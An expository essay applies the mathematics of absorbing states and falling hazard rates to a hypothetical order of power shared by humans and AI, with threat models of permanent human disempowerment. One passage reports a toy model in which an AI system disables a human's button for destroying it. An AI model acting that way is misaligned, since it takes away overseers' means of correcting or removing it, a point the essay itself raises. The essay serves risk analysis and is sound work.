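# Eventual absorption under random shocks, and whether falling hazard rates avoid it

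## What an absorbing state is and what it means for power shared by humans and AI

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave once it has entered. Extinction is the standard example. A population can shrink and recover many times, but once it reaches zero it stays there. Ecologists use the idea to work out how long populations last, and reliability engineers use closely related mathematics for parts that can't be repaired.

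The idea is also relevant to advanced AI. Suppose humans and AI systems come to share power, and neither side can simply remove the other. Wars, technical failures and political crises will still happen, and any of them might end the sharing for good. If that chance never goes away, it seems the arrangement must eventually fail, however well people handle each crisis.

### When the chance of failure is constant

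In the simplest case, the chance of absorption (entry into an absorbing state) is the same in every period. If that chance is p, the probability of avoiding absorption for n periods is (1 − p)ⁿ. As long as p is above zero, however small, this probability falls towards zero as n grows.

The average wait until absorption is 1/p periods. The process is certain to enter the first period, enters the second with probability 1 − p, enters the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of periods is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

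If the chance of absorption is 1% per century, the probability of survival is 37% after 100 centuries and about 0.004% after 1,000. The average wait is 100 centuries, although half of all such processes end within the first 69, because a few very long survivors pull the average up. The expected remaining time doesn't depend on age, so a process that has already lasted 1,000 centuries still has, on average, 100 to go.

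If the chance is cut to 0.1% per century, survival for 1,000 centuries becomes 37% likely, and survival for 10,000 centuries about 0.005% likely. The probability of survival falls ten times more slowly but still approaches zero. With a constant chance of failure, safety work delays failure, possibly for a very long time, but gives no chance of lasting for ever.

The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used this model. It accepted only one ethical reason to give the welfare of future generations less weight than our own, which was that they might never exist. It treated the end of the world as the first event in a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a fixed average rate. At a rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century, compared with 36.8% at 1% a year. The review mainly used 0.1%, and said that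 even this seemed high.

They had in mind a shock from outside, like a meteorite, which the policies under study could neither cause nor prevent. That is harder to assume when humans and AI share power, because the response to one crisis may change the odds in the next.

### Hazard rates and total hazard

The number p is an example of a hazard rate, the chance of absorption in a period given that it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is 1% per century, the chance today that absorption will happen in exactly the 101st century is 0.37%, because the process must first go a hundred centuries without absorption. If it does, the chance of absorption in the 101st century is still 1%. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant and may show a different speed at the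 next.

The total hazard is the hazard rate added up over all future time. In continuous time, if H(t) is the hazard accumulated up to time t, the probability of surviving to t is exactly e^(−H(t)). As IEEE's *Hazard Function* explains, the hazard rate at every moment therefore determines the whole distribution of failure times.

Accumulated hazard is the sum of the hazard over time, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. At 1% per century, it reaches 1 after 100 centuries, when the chance that absorption has happened is about 63%. After 1,000 centuries it is 10, and the chance is above 99.99%.

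The eventual survival probability is the chance that absorption never happens. Under a constant positive hazard rate, the total hazard over all time is infinite, so this probability is zero. If the hazard rate falls fast enough, the total hazard is finite and the probability is above zero.

Eventual absorption can be certain even if the danger varies from period to period. Real arrangements have good and bad spells, which mathematicians describe as states. A state is everything about the process at a given moment that affects what happens next. A shock is a random event that can push the process towards absorption, often by moving it from a safer state to a more dangerous one.

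LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* contains the basic theorem. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on its present state. If a chain has finitely many states and can reach an absorbing state from every one of them, it eventually enters an absorbing state with probability 1, even if the route there is long and each step on it is unlikely.

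The proof uses the fewest steps in which the process could reach absorption from each non-absorbing state. If m is the largest of these counts, then the chance of avoiding absorption for m steps from any starting point is at most some number q below 1. The chance of avoiding it for 2m steps is then at most q², for 3m steps at most q³, and so on, and these bounds shrink to zero.

The proof needs a single q that works for every round, which finitely many states and fixed probabilities guarantee. If the probabilities improve over time, each round may have its own q, with these values approaching 1, and the proof no longer works.

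### A mixed order and the ways it could end

In a mixed order, humans and AI systems both hold real power and neither can simply remove the other's. For example, AI systems might run the power grid, most research and much of public administration, and no ministry could take those jobs back without months of disruption. Humans would own the chip factories, command the armed forces and have the power to change the rules under which the AI systems operate. Either side could do the other great damage, and each would depend on the other's cooperation.

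A toy model in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) illustrates part of this. The paper designs an objective that makes an AI system protect human power, measured by the range of goals people can attain. In the model, a human has two buttons, one that pauses the system and one that destroys it, and the system can enable or disable each. For most settings of the model, the system leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause deprives the human of the system's help temporarily, whereas destruction does so permanently.

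The human in this model can interrupt the AI system but cannot get rid of it. Only the system's objective protects the human. This is a fragile kind of mixed order, because an error in the objective would leave the human with no independent control over the system.

Power-sharing between humans and AI could end permanently in several ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines three of the bad ones. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse leaves people alive but unable ever to restore a viable civilization. In permanent human disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic way to regain it. People might still be numerous, healthy and rich in this case.

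The remaining possibility is that humans take all power back from AI systems and keep it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki have no reason to list this among their catastrophes, but it would also end the mixed order. It is harder to make permanent than it may sound, because people who have built powerful AI once can usually build it again. Sole human control is absorbing only if something, such as a ban that never lapses, rules out a return to shared power. Even then, it is absorbing only with respect to power sharing, since humans could still die out for other reasons.

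### Setbacks and absorption

Suppose a government hands its military logistics to an AI system, the system fails in a crisis, and for two years no human institution can effectively overrule the remaining systems. Then a new legislature restores the old controls. The arrangement changed state twice, but it never entered an absorbing state, because humans recovered the influence they had lost.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the same criterion. They define disempowerment as a loss of control in which the means of restoring it are also permanently gone, which excludes dependence on AI, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control. They also distinguish how little influence humans have at a given moment from how likely the loss is to prove permanent. Neither measure, however bad, shows that humanity has already been disempowered.

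Reliability engineers also distinguish permanent failures from repairable ones. NIST defines hazard rates only for items that are not repaired. For a machine that is repaired and runs again after failing, engineers instead measure the rate at which failures occur. Counting every AI-related crisis as an absorption would confuse the two rates and greatly overstate the hazard rate.

A toy model illustrates how much the ability to recover can prolong a mixed order. In each period, a balanced order has a 10% chance of becoming weakened. A weakened order has a 90% chance of returning to balance, a 1% chance of absorption and a 9% chance of staying weakened. Starting from balance, the order goes through 91 setbacks and lasts 1,010 periods on average. If a weakened order can't recover but still has a 1% chance of absorption in each period, the average life drops to 110 periods. Absorption is certain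 in both versions, but the chance of recovery delays it by an average of 900 periods.

Fast recovery from shocks does not by itself show that a system is safe, because the system may settle into a bad state. In simulations reported in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), shocks to trust, physical systems and governance wore off within 4.0 to 7.4 units of model time under moderate governance. Without governance the system also settled quickly, but into low coexistence and high conflict. Even that state need not be absorbing, since people might be able to move the system out of it by introducing governance later.

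Whether a hard case counts as absorbing depends on what "realistic" means. In the strict mathematical sense, a state with any fixed chance of escape is not absorbing, even if the chance is one in a million per century. For the people living in it, though, an average wait of 100 million years would be practically permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki use the practical definition, which is hard to apply because nobody can observe permanence directly. As they point out, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. To show that it is, one has to explain what blocks it.

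At least one AI design already assumes that the system can fail permanently. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system's world model, the internal simulation it uses to predict the results of its actions, include a positive rate at which the system itself becomes permanently corrupt. In this model, a corrupt system works to reduce human power, so a system that plans with the model has a reason, while it is still sound, to keep people from depending on it too heavily.

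The rate is a planning assumption and does not estimate how often real systems go wrong. It is a constant hazard, meaning the chance of going wrong is the same at every step. If that chance is one in a thousand, the system has a 37% chance of still being sound after 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance after 10,000.

Humans can recover from a corrupt AI system if they can switch it off and replace it. In the two-button model, the system never turns corrupt, so disabling its own destroy button appears to help the human. If the system can turn corrupt, disabling the button may remove the means of recovery and could well do more harm than good.

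### Whether, when and where

Three questions about absorption are easy to confuse: whether it is certain in the long run, how soon it is likely to happen, and in which state the process ends. In a standard example from LibreTexts, a drunk man walks along a street with corners numbered 0 to 4, going left or right with equal probability at each corner until he reaches his home at corner 0 or a bar at corner 4, where he stays. Absorption is certain from every corner. From corner 2, it takes four steps on average, and he is equally likely to end up at home or at the bar. From corner 1, it takes three steps on average, and he gets home three times out of four.

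Even when absorption is certain, it can take an extremely long time. In a deterministic model, a healthy population settles at a stable size and stays there forever, but *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (2009) describes how one large fluctuation eventually drives the same population to zero in a random model. This usually takes vastly longer than the population needs to recover from an ordinary disturbance.

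During that long wait, the population behaves almost exactly like the constant-hazard process. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) argues that this is because the final decline is short compared with the time the population persists. We can therefore divide time into stretches as long as such a decline, each with the same tiny chance of extinction. Stable systems tend to produce a constant hazard rate by themselves if the conditions around them do not change, so the constant rate is more than a convenient simplification.

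How small the chance is depends on the size of the system. For a broad class of random models with a stable equilibrium, *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) proves that the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with system size. It would be rash to assume the same of a society in which humans and AI share power. Large numbers help most when misfortunes strike individuals separately and average out, but a world war or a flaw shared by every copy of an AI system hits everyone at once.

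The outcome can depend on luck as much as on the starting point. One set of simulations in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) ran 1,000 shock sequences from the same initial state, and humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of them.

A second absorbing state also changes what safety work can achieve. Suppose that in each century, an order in which humans and AI share power has a 0.3% chance of ending in the permanent loss of human power and a 0.7% chance of ending in permanent human control. It lasts 100 centuries on average and has a 30% probability of ending in loss. Halving the first chance to 0.15% raises the average life only to about 118 centuries, but it cuts the probability of loss to about 18%. Loss becomes less likely ever to happen because the order may end in permanent human control first, whereas if loss were the only possible ending, lowering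 a constant hazard would only delay it.

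## How fast a hazard must fall for survival to be possible

A mixed order with a constant hazard is certain to end, but one whose hazard falls fast enough may last forever, and there is an exact threshold for how fast it must fall.

### The test is a finite total

Let h₁ be the hazard in the first period, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. To last n periods, the order has to get through each of them in turn, so its probability of doing so is the product

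(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

The eventual survival probability is the limit of this product as n grows. If every h is below 1, so that no single period is certain to be fatal, this limit is above zero when the total hazard h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite and zero when the total is infinite.

If the hazards add up to infinity, the chance of surviving forever is zero. This follows because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h). If we replace each factor 1 − h in the product with e^(−h), we see that the chance of lasting n periods is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.

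Now suppose the hazards add up to a finite total. Then after some period, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The chance of absorption in those remaining periods is no more than the sum of their hazards, so an order that gets that far has at least an even chance of never failing. An order has some chance of getting that far, because only finitely many periods come first and it has some chance of surviving each. The chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

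In continuous time, the survival probability S falls by δ(t) × S × dt over a short interval dt, where δ(t) is the hazard rate. Solving this equation gives the exponential formula, S = exp(−∫δ). Integrating δ over all future time gives the total hazard, which determines the exact probability of surviving forever as well as whether that probability is above zero. A total hazard of 0.1 gives about a 90% chance of surviving forever, and a total of 5 gives about 0.7%.

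With discrete periods, e^(−total) slightly overestimates the probability of never failing, which statisticians sometimes call the "cure fraction". *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of research on human lifespans, corrects this by counting each period as −log(1 − h) instead of h. This makes almost no difference for small hazards, since a 1% hazard counts as 0.01005, but a 50% hazard counts as 0.69.

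In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply the continuous version to human-made catastrophes that would end civilization or permanently ruin it. They plot the hazard rate over time, and survival is possible only if the area under the curve is finite. This "roughly" requires that the world eventually grow ever safer.

The word "roughly" is needed because, in continuous time, survival is still possible if the hazard rate keeps jumping back up, provided the jumps become short enough. Suppose an order has one crisis per century and is safe in between. During each crisis the hazard rate is 10% a year, but the first crisis lasts a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The total hazard is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2, which leaves an 82% chance of lasting forever, even though the crises never stop or become less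 intense.

### A hazard can fall to zero and still be fatal

Suppose the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving up to and including the period with hazard 1/N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. By the time the hazard is down to one in a thousand, the chance of having survived is also one in a thousand. Absorption is certain. The hazards add up to infinity, although slowly: 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms together are more than 1/2, so are the next eight, and so on without end.

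The average life of such an order is infinite, even though half of them end in the first period and all of them end eventually. The average is the sum of the chances of entering each period, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. A long expected life therefore does not prove that an order has any chance of lasting forever.

If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the squares of the earlier ones, they add up to about 0.645. Since 1 − 1/N² equals (N − 1)/N × (N + 1)/N, most of the product cancels again, and the chance of surviving through the period with hazard 1/N² is (N + 1)/(2N). This chance falls towards 1/2 but never below it, so half of these orders last for ever.

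In *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong consider hazard rates that fall like k/t^α, where t is time and k and α are constants. The total hazard over all time is finite only if α is greater than 1. Suppose the rate is 10% per century when t is one century, and we measure survival from then on. The probability of surviving forever is 90% if α is 2, 82% if it is 1.5, 37% if it is 1.1 and about 0.005% if it is 1.01. If α is exactly 1, the probability is zero.

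Over a long but limited time, these differences can have almost no effect on the chance of survival. The order has a 50% chance of lasting until t reaches 1,000 centuries if α is 1, and a 51% chance if α is 1.01, so people living through that period could hardly tell which hazard they faced.

There is also no slowest rate of decline that still allows survival. Sandberg and Armstrong show this by taking any sequence of hazards that leaves some chance of surviving forever and repeating one of its periods. The new sequence declines more slowly, but its survival probability is still above zero, because it equals the old one multiplied by the chance of surviving the repeated period.

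Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger and safety both grow. Technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k, while policies and protective tools multiply it by (1 + t)^(−2), so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k − 2). For k below 1, the total hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k). The total is 2 at k = 0.5, which gives a 14% chance of survival, and 10 at k = 0.9, which gives a chance of about 0.005%. At k = 1.5 the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but its total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The protective measures improve at the same pace in all three cases. A year-to-year fall in risk is therefore weak evidence that protection is keeping up, because the fall may be too slow for survival to be possible.

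### Hazards that shrink by a fixed fraction

A hazard that loses the same fraction of its size in every period always has a finite total. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives an example. If humanity reduced its existential risk to 1% per century and kept it there, its expected remaining lifespan would be only 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46%. Ord thinks such a decline is possible, partly because one generation's institutions can protect the next.

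If the hazard starts at h and each period's hazard is r times the one before, the hazards add up to h/(1 − r). For Ord's series, this sum is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and more than half of it comes from the first seven centuries.

David Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, gives a more intuitive measure called "years at risk". It is the time over which a constant hazard, fixed at its starting level, would carry as much total risk as the falling hazard does over an endless future. For this kind of decline it is 1/(1 − r) periods, so Ord's series is about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1%. The comparison is approximate because Eubanks shrinks the logarithm of the survival probability and Ord shrinks the hazard itself, but at these levels the two are nearly the same.

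A mixed order might well start with a hazard much higher than 1%. If the hazard starts at 20% per century and falls by a tenth each century, the order has about a 12% chance of lasting forever. If the hazard falls by half each century instead, the chance is about 65%. The table gives the eventual survival probability for several combinations.

| Hazard in the first century | Falls by 1% per century | Falls by 10% per century | Falls by 50% per century |
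|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | less than one in a billion | 12% | 65% |

The percentages at the top are fractions of the current hazard, so a 20% hazard that falls by 10% becomes 18%.

Starting safer and improving faster are partly interchangeable ways to raise an order's chance of survival. If the hazard starts at 20% and falls by a tenth per century, we can halve the sum of the hazards over all centuries either by starting at 10% or by doubling the rate of decline to a fifth. The chance of survival rises from 12% to about 36% with the safer start, or 35% with the faster decline. But an order that starts at 20% must still get through its first century, so its chance of lasting for ever can't exceed 80%, however fast the hazard falls afterwards.

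Researchers found the same divide for nuclear war during the Cold War. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compared deterrence to endless Russian roulette with a many-chambered gun, which assumes that the risk stays above some fixed level. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, modelled a risk that falls from year to year. If the annual probability of war falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. If the annual probability does not fall, or if the proportional reduction shrinks at a constant rate, the probability that war eventually happens is 1.

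If the yearly reductions in risk keep shrinking, the risk can fall every year and war can still be certain in the end. Suppose the annual risk starts at 1%, and arms control reduces it by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on, with each percentage reduction a tenth smaller than the one before. The remaining risk is 1% × 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.919 × …. The reductions add up to only 1, so by the finite-total test this product doesn't go to zero. The risk levels off at about 0.36% a year, which is enough to make war certain eventually.

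### What could make a hazard fall

Copying is one way to make the hazard fall steadily. Eubanks imagines keeping copies of data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a given year. The owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, so year n begins with n drives. If the drives fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in year n is (1/2)ⁿ, and the data has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever.

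Sandberg and Armstrong prove that far fewer copies are enough, because the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time, if it grows fast enough. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of destruction per period. If the number of copies is the logarithm of t to base 5, the hazard falls like 1/t^1.43 and survival is possible, but with base 20 the hazard falls like 1/t^0.77 and destruction is certain. After a million periods, there are about nine copies in the first case and about five in the second.

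In a mixed order, the equivalent of a copy might be a safeguard that can prevent a permanent loss of human power by itself, such as a court whose rulings AI systems can't evade or a power grid that people can run by hand. If absorption requires every safeguard to fail in the same period, each new independent safeguard multiplies the hazard by a number below 1. This is much harder to arrange with safeguards than with hard drives, because a new court may rely on the same software as the old one, and somebody has to notice when a safeguard has failed and rebuild it.

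Some dependence between copies does little harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fraction of the copies always share the same fate and the rest fail independently. If that fraction is half, the owner needs about twice as many copies, and logarithmic growth is still enough. A danger that can destroy all the copies at once, such as Eubanks's example of a giant comet, is much worse. If its probability never falls towards zero, no number of copies makes indefinite survival possible. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to dominate in practice, since the chance of many separate accidents at once soon becomes tiny in comparison.

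### Hazard floors

A shared danger of this kind keeps the hazard from falling below some level above zero. The order then does no better than one with a constant hazard at that level, so absorption is certain, however far or fast the hazard falls before reaching it.

Absorption can be certain even if the hazard sometimes falls below the floor. If one century in every hundred brings a 1% chance of absorption and the other ninety-nine are safe, the total hazard over time is still infinite. For example, an order that is safe in normal times but carries the same small risk at every change of regime will eventually end if such changes keep happening.

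Removing most sources of danger is not enough either. The hazard rates of independent sources add up, so one source whose hazard has an infinite total over time makes absorption certain even if all the others disappear. If people and AI systems got on perfectly, asteroids and supervolcanoes would still threaten them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural catastrophes out of their model and cite an estimate that puts humanity's natural extinction hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year. That is very low, but it might not fall any further.

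In this model, halting technological progress also puts a floor under the hazard rate. Every level of technology has some positive hazard, so a civilization that stays at one level faces that hazard forever. A pause could still help if it gave people time to make the next step safer, but a permanent stop would only delay the civilization's end.

A low floor on the hazard can have little effect on survival for a long time. Suppose the hazard follows Ord's series until it reaches 0.01% per century, in the 45th century, and then stays there. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 82%, compared with 90% without the floor. After 10,000 centuries it is 33%, and after 100,000 it is about 0.004%.

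### When for ever is longer than anyone needs

Sandberg and Armstrong point out that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, in which case no copy of anything would survive. A mixed order that lasted until then would have lasted no longer without its floor. Over a finite horizon, survival depends on the hazard that accumulates before the horizon, so certain absorption in infinite time is irrelevant.

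A constant existential risk, however small, makes catastrophe certain only if the future is infinite. Suppose the future ends when the last stars die in a trillion years, and the risk falls to 1 in 100 trillion a year and stays there. The total hazard is a trillion divided by 100 trillion, or 0.01, so the chance of catastrophe before the stars die is about 1%.

If the annual hazard never falls below f, the total hazard over T years is at least f × T, so the chance of surviving those years is at most e^(−fT). The table shows the highest constant annual hazard that gives a 99%, 90% or 50% chance of surviving to each horizon.

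| Horizon | For a 99% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 9.5 trillion | 1 in 1.4 trillion |

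These figures hold only if there is no danger before the hazard reaches its floor. They also depend on the value of that floor, which we don't know.

The finite-horizon reply is correct, but a long horizon requires a very low hazard. The *Stern Review*'s rate of 1 in 1,000 a year gives a less than even chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an order would need a floor of about 1 in 10 million a year, which is 100 times lower than 0.1% per century. For someone who cares about the next few centuries, a floor of 1 in a million a year hardly matters, and the hazard in the early years matters far more.

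The difference between a finite and an infinite total hazard also matters less over a finite horizon. The hazard that starts at 10% per century and falls in proportion to 1/t is certain to be fatal eventually, but it leaves an even chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. A constant hazard of 1% per century leaves less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting that long. An order whose total hazard is infinite may therefore still be well worth having, and much better than one with a constant hazard.

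### When the hazard depends on the order's strength

So far the hazard has been a fixed function of time. In a real mixed order, it would depend on the order's condition, which shocks can improve or damage. A strong order might have many working safeguards and broad public support, while a weak one might collapse after a single crisis.

Absorption is certain under a much weaker condition than a constant hazard. It is enough that in every period of some fixed length, say 100 centuries, the chance of absorption is at least some fixed amount, say 1%, whatever condition the order is in and whatever has happened before. The order may therefore be perfectly safe for much of the time, but not for a whole period. The proof is the same as for finite Markov chains, but it doesn't need finitely many states or fixed probabilities.

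An order can escape absorption if its strength can grow without limit. The simplest model is a random walk, in which strength is a whole number that rises by one with probability u in each period and otherwise falls by one. The order is absorbed when its strength reaches zero. An order at level 200 can't be absorbed within the next 100 periods, because it loses at most one level per period. Since there is no highest level, however many periods we consider, an order can be strong enough to be safe for all of them.

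The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who bets one dollar at a time. Karl Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, derives the probability of ruin by first giving the gambler a target of N dollars. Let w(i) be the chance of reaching the target before going broke, starting with i dollars. After one bet the gambler has either i + 1 or i − 1 dollars, so

w(i) = u × w(i + 1) + (1 − u) × w(i − 1).

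Rearranging this gives

w(i + 1) − w(i) = ρ × (w(i) − w(i − 1)), where ρ = (1 − u)/u.

Each extra dollar therefore improves the gambler's chances by ρ times as much as the dollar before it. Since w(0) is 0 and w(N) is 1, adding up these steps gives w(i) = (1 − ρ^i)/(1 − ρ^N). If u is above 1/2, then ρ is below 1, and ρ^N approaches 0 as the target N grows. The chance of never going broke is then 1 − ρ^i, so the probability of ruin is ρ^i = ((1 − u)/u)^i.

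For an order that gains strength in 60% of periods and starts at level 5, the probability of absorption is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. The probability is 67% from level 1 and about 1.7% from level 10. If the order gains strength in only 51% of periods, the probability from level 5 is 82%. If it gains strength in half of periods or fewer, absorption is certain from any level.

The finite-total test still applies here. Most surviving orders become steadily stronger, so the hazard for a surviving order falls fast enough to have a finite total. The hazard falls because an order tends to gain more in good periods than it loses in bad ones, and because its strength has no upper limit.

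### A ceiling on strength

If strength cannot rise above some level K, ruin is again certain. An order at any level would be ruined by K bad periods in a row. For u = 0.6, the chance of ruin within the next K periods is therefore at least 0.4^K, which is tiny but the same for every order and at all times.

The wait before collapse can still be very long. Suppose an order at the ceiling stays there when it would otherwise have risen. If it starts at level 5 with u = 0.6, it lasts about 730 periods on average with a ceiling of 10, about 43,000 with a ceiling of 20, about 2.5 million with a ceiling of 30, and more than 8 billion with a ceiling of 50. Each ten levels added to the ceiling multiply the average wait by nearly 60. The 13% risk of an early collapse hardly changes, because it depends on what happens before the order becomes strong.

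Peter Jagers and Sergei Zuyev (2020) prove in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct* that a population with even a soft ceiling on its size is certain to die out. The population in their model may grow past its ceiling K, but above K it no longer grows on average. Each change in size also has at least a fixed positive probability of being the death of a single individual. Under these assumptions, the population always comes back below K. Each time it does, it has at least a fixed positive chance of dying out through an unbroken run of deaths before it grows back, so one of these runs eventually happens. The proof allows births and deaths to depend on the population's whole history in almost any way.

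The argument that extinction is certain depends on the fixed minimum probability. Jagers and Zuyev note that if the chance of the last individual's death falls quickly enough from one change to the next, the population may survive for ever, even though extinction remains possible at every point. So a ceiling on an order's size or power would not make its failure certain if the order kept learning how to recover from its weakest condition, and if its chance of failing there fell fast enough for the sum of those chances to be finite.

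Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied the disappearance of surnames in the 1870s and concluded that every surname must eventually die out. This is true when room is limited, but a family that grows on average and has unlimited room has some chance of growing for ever. *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (Kais Hamza, Peter Jagers and Fima Klebaner, 2014) describes the typical life of a population with limited room. If it doesn't die out early, it grows to around its ceiling, K, in a time proportional to the logarithm of K, stays there for a time that grows exponentially with K, and then dies out over another period proportional to the logarithm of K. This happens even if the population never damages its habitat.

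Whether the wait grows exponentially depends on where the shocks come from. In the random walk, each shock removes at most one level, so only a long run of bad luck can ruin a strong order. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) considers environmental changes that alter the birth and death rates of a whole population at once. If these changes are weak, the average time to extinction still grows exponentially with the ceiling. If they are strong but brief, it grows only as a power of the ceiling. If they are strong and long-lasting, a higher ceiling doesn't lengthen it. According to a review, *Stochastic models of population extinction* (2010), the most likely path to extinction under strong, brief changes is a spell of conditions so bad that the population declines almost predictably, even without a run of individual accidents.

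Suppose we add to the random walk a 1 in 10,000 chance in each period of a disaster that destroys the order whatever its strength. The order then lasts fewer than 10,000 periods on average, whether its strength is capped at 50 levels or has no ceiling.

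## The view that shared power must fail sooner or later

A mixed order can last forever only if its hazard falls fast enough, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would. Even small risks make eventual failure certain if they are repeated often enough. Competition may favour AI systems that serve themselves over those that serve people. Human influence may also erode through steps that each make sense at the time but are hard to undo. If any of these arguments is right, a mixed order is temporary. The argument from repeated risks leaves open what would replace it, while the arguments from competition and erosion suggest that humans would lose their power.

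### Repeated exposure to a small risk

The argument from repeated exposure comes mainly from the debate about nuclear weapons. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade a mathematical certainty. The decade passed without one, but other people continued to call nuclear war certain without setting a deadline. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, cites two of them: Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis. Both held that nuclear war will eventually happen if the world keeps large nuclear arsenals.

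Hellman uses his comparison with Russian roulette to explain why lowering the odds of nuclear war only delays it. Someone who plays once a day with a six-chambered revolver lasts six days on average. With 600 chambers he lasts 600 days, but he is just as certain to die. In the nuclear version, every small war and every computer error counts as a pull of the trigger. The United States had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman concludes that halving the arsenals would not prevent an eventual war, and that even abolishing them would not, because people would still know how to build new weapons. In his view, the only way out is to give up the whole mentality of war.

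Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, extend the argument to every risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which nobody can recover. If it is reasonable to take a tiny risk of ruin once, it is reasonable to take it again, and with enough repetitions the probability of ruin approaches 1. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. A good record so far does not show that a risk is safe to take, because evidence of ruin comes too late to act on.

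People might reasonably accept the one-off risk of giving a new AI model more authority than the last one had, or of a single military stand-off between states with AI-run armies. But a mixed order that lasted thousands of years would face thousands of such risks.

The conclusion follows if every exposure carries at least some fixed risk above zero, or more generally if the risks add up to infinity. Neither Hellman nor Taleb and colleagues show that they do. A risk may be reasonable to take once but not again. A society that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 today could accept at most 1 in 20,000 next time, and if it kept halving its limit, the risks would never add up to more than 1 in 5,000.

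Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. They argue that nature is relatively safe because most of its failures stay local, whereas in a tightly connected system one failure can spread to everything. So a mixed order would be in more danger if the same few AI systems ran every country than if its parts could fail separately.

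They also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can justify any chance of it. This argument doesn't help when every option carries some risk of ruin. Sharing power with AI systems might end in ruin, but so might a war to remove them. If both options are infinitely bad in expectation, we can't rank them by expected value, and we still have to ask which is less likely to end in ruin.

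Hellman's practical advice assumes that the risk can keep falling. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he estimates that nuclear deterrence has around a 1% chance of failing each year. Elsewhere, he recommends halving the threat repeatedly, with the aim of making it a thousand times smaller. If each halving took ten years and the halvings never stopped, the yearly risks would add up to 20%, which gives about an 82% chance that deterrence never fails. If the halvings stopped at a thousandth of today's risk, deterrence would be certain to fail eventually, but the chance that it had failed would take about 50,000 years to reach one half.

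### When one crisis changes the odds of the next

The political scientist Joseph Nye compares human affairs to loaded dice rather than coin flips in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), because what happens on one throw can change the odds on the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

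The case for inevitability, as Nye presents it, contains an arithmetic error. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% in each 40-year period, the chance over 8,000 years (200 periods) is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, not the 99% he reports. Reaching 99% would take more than 18,000 years.

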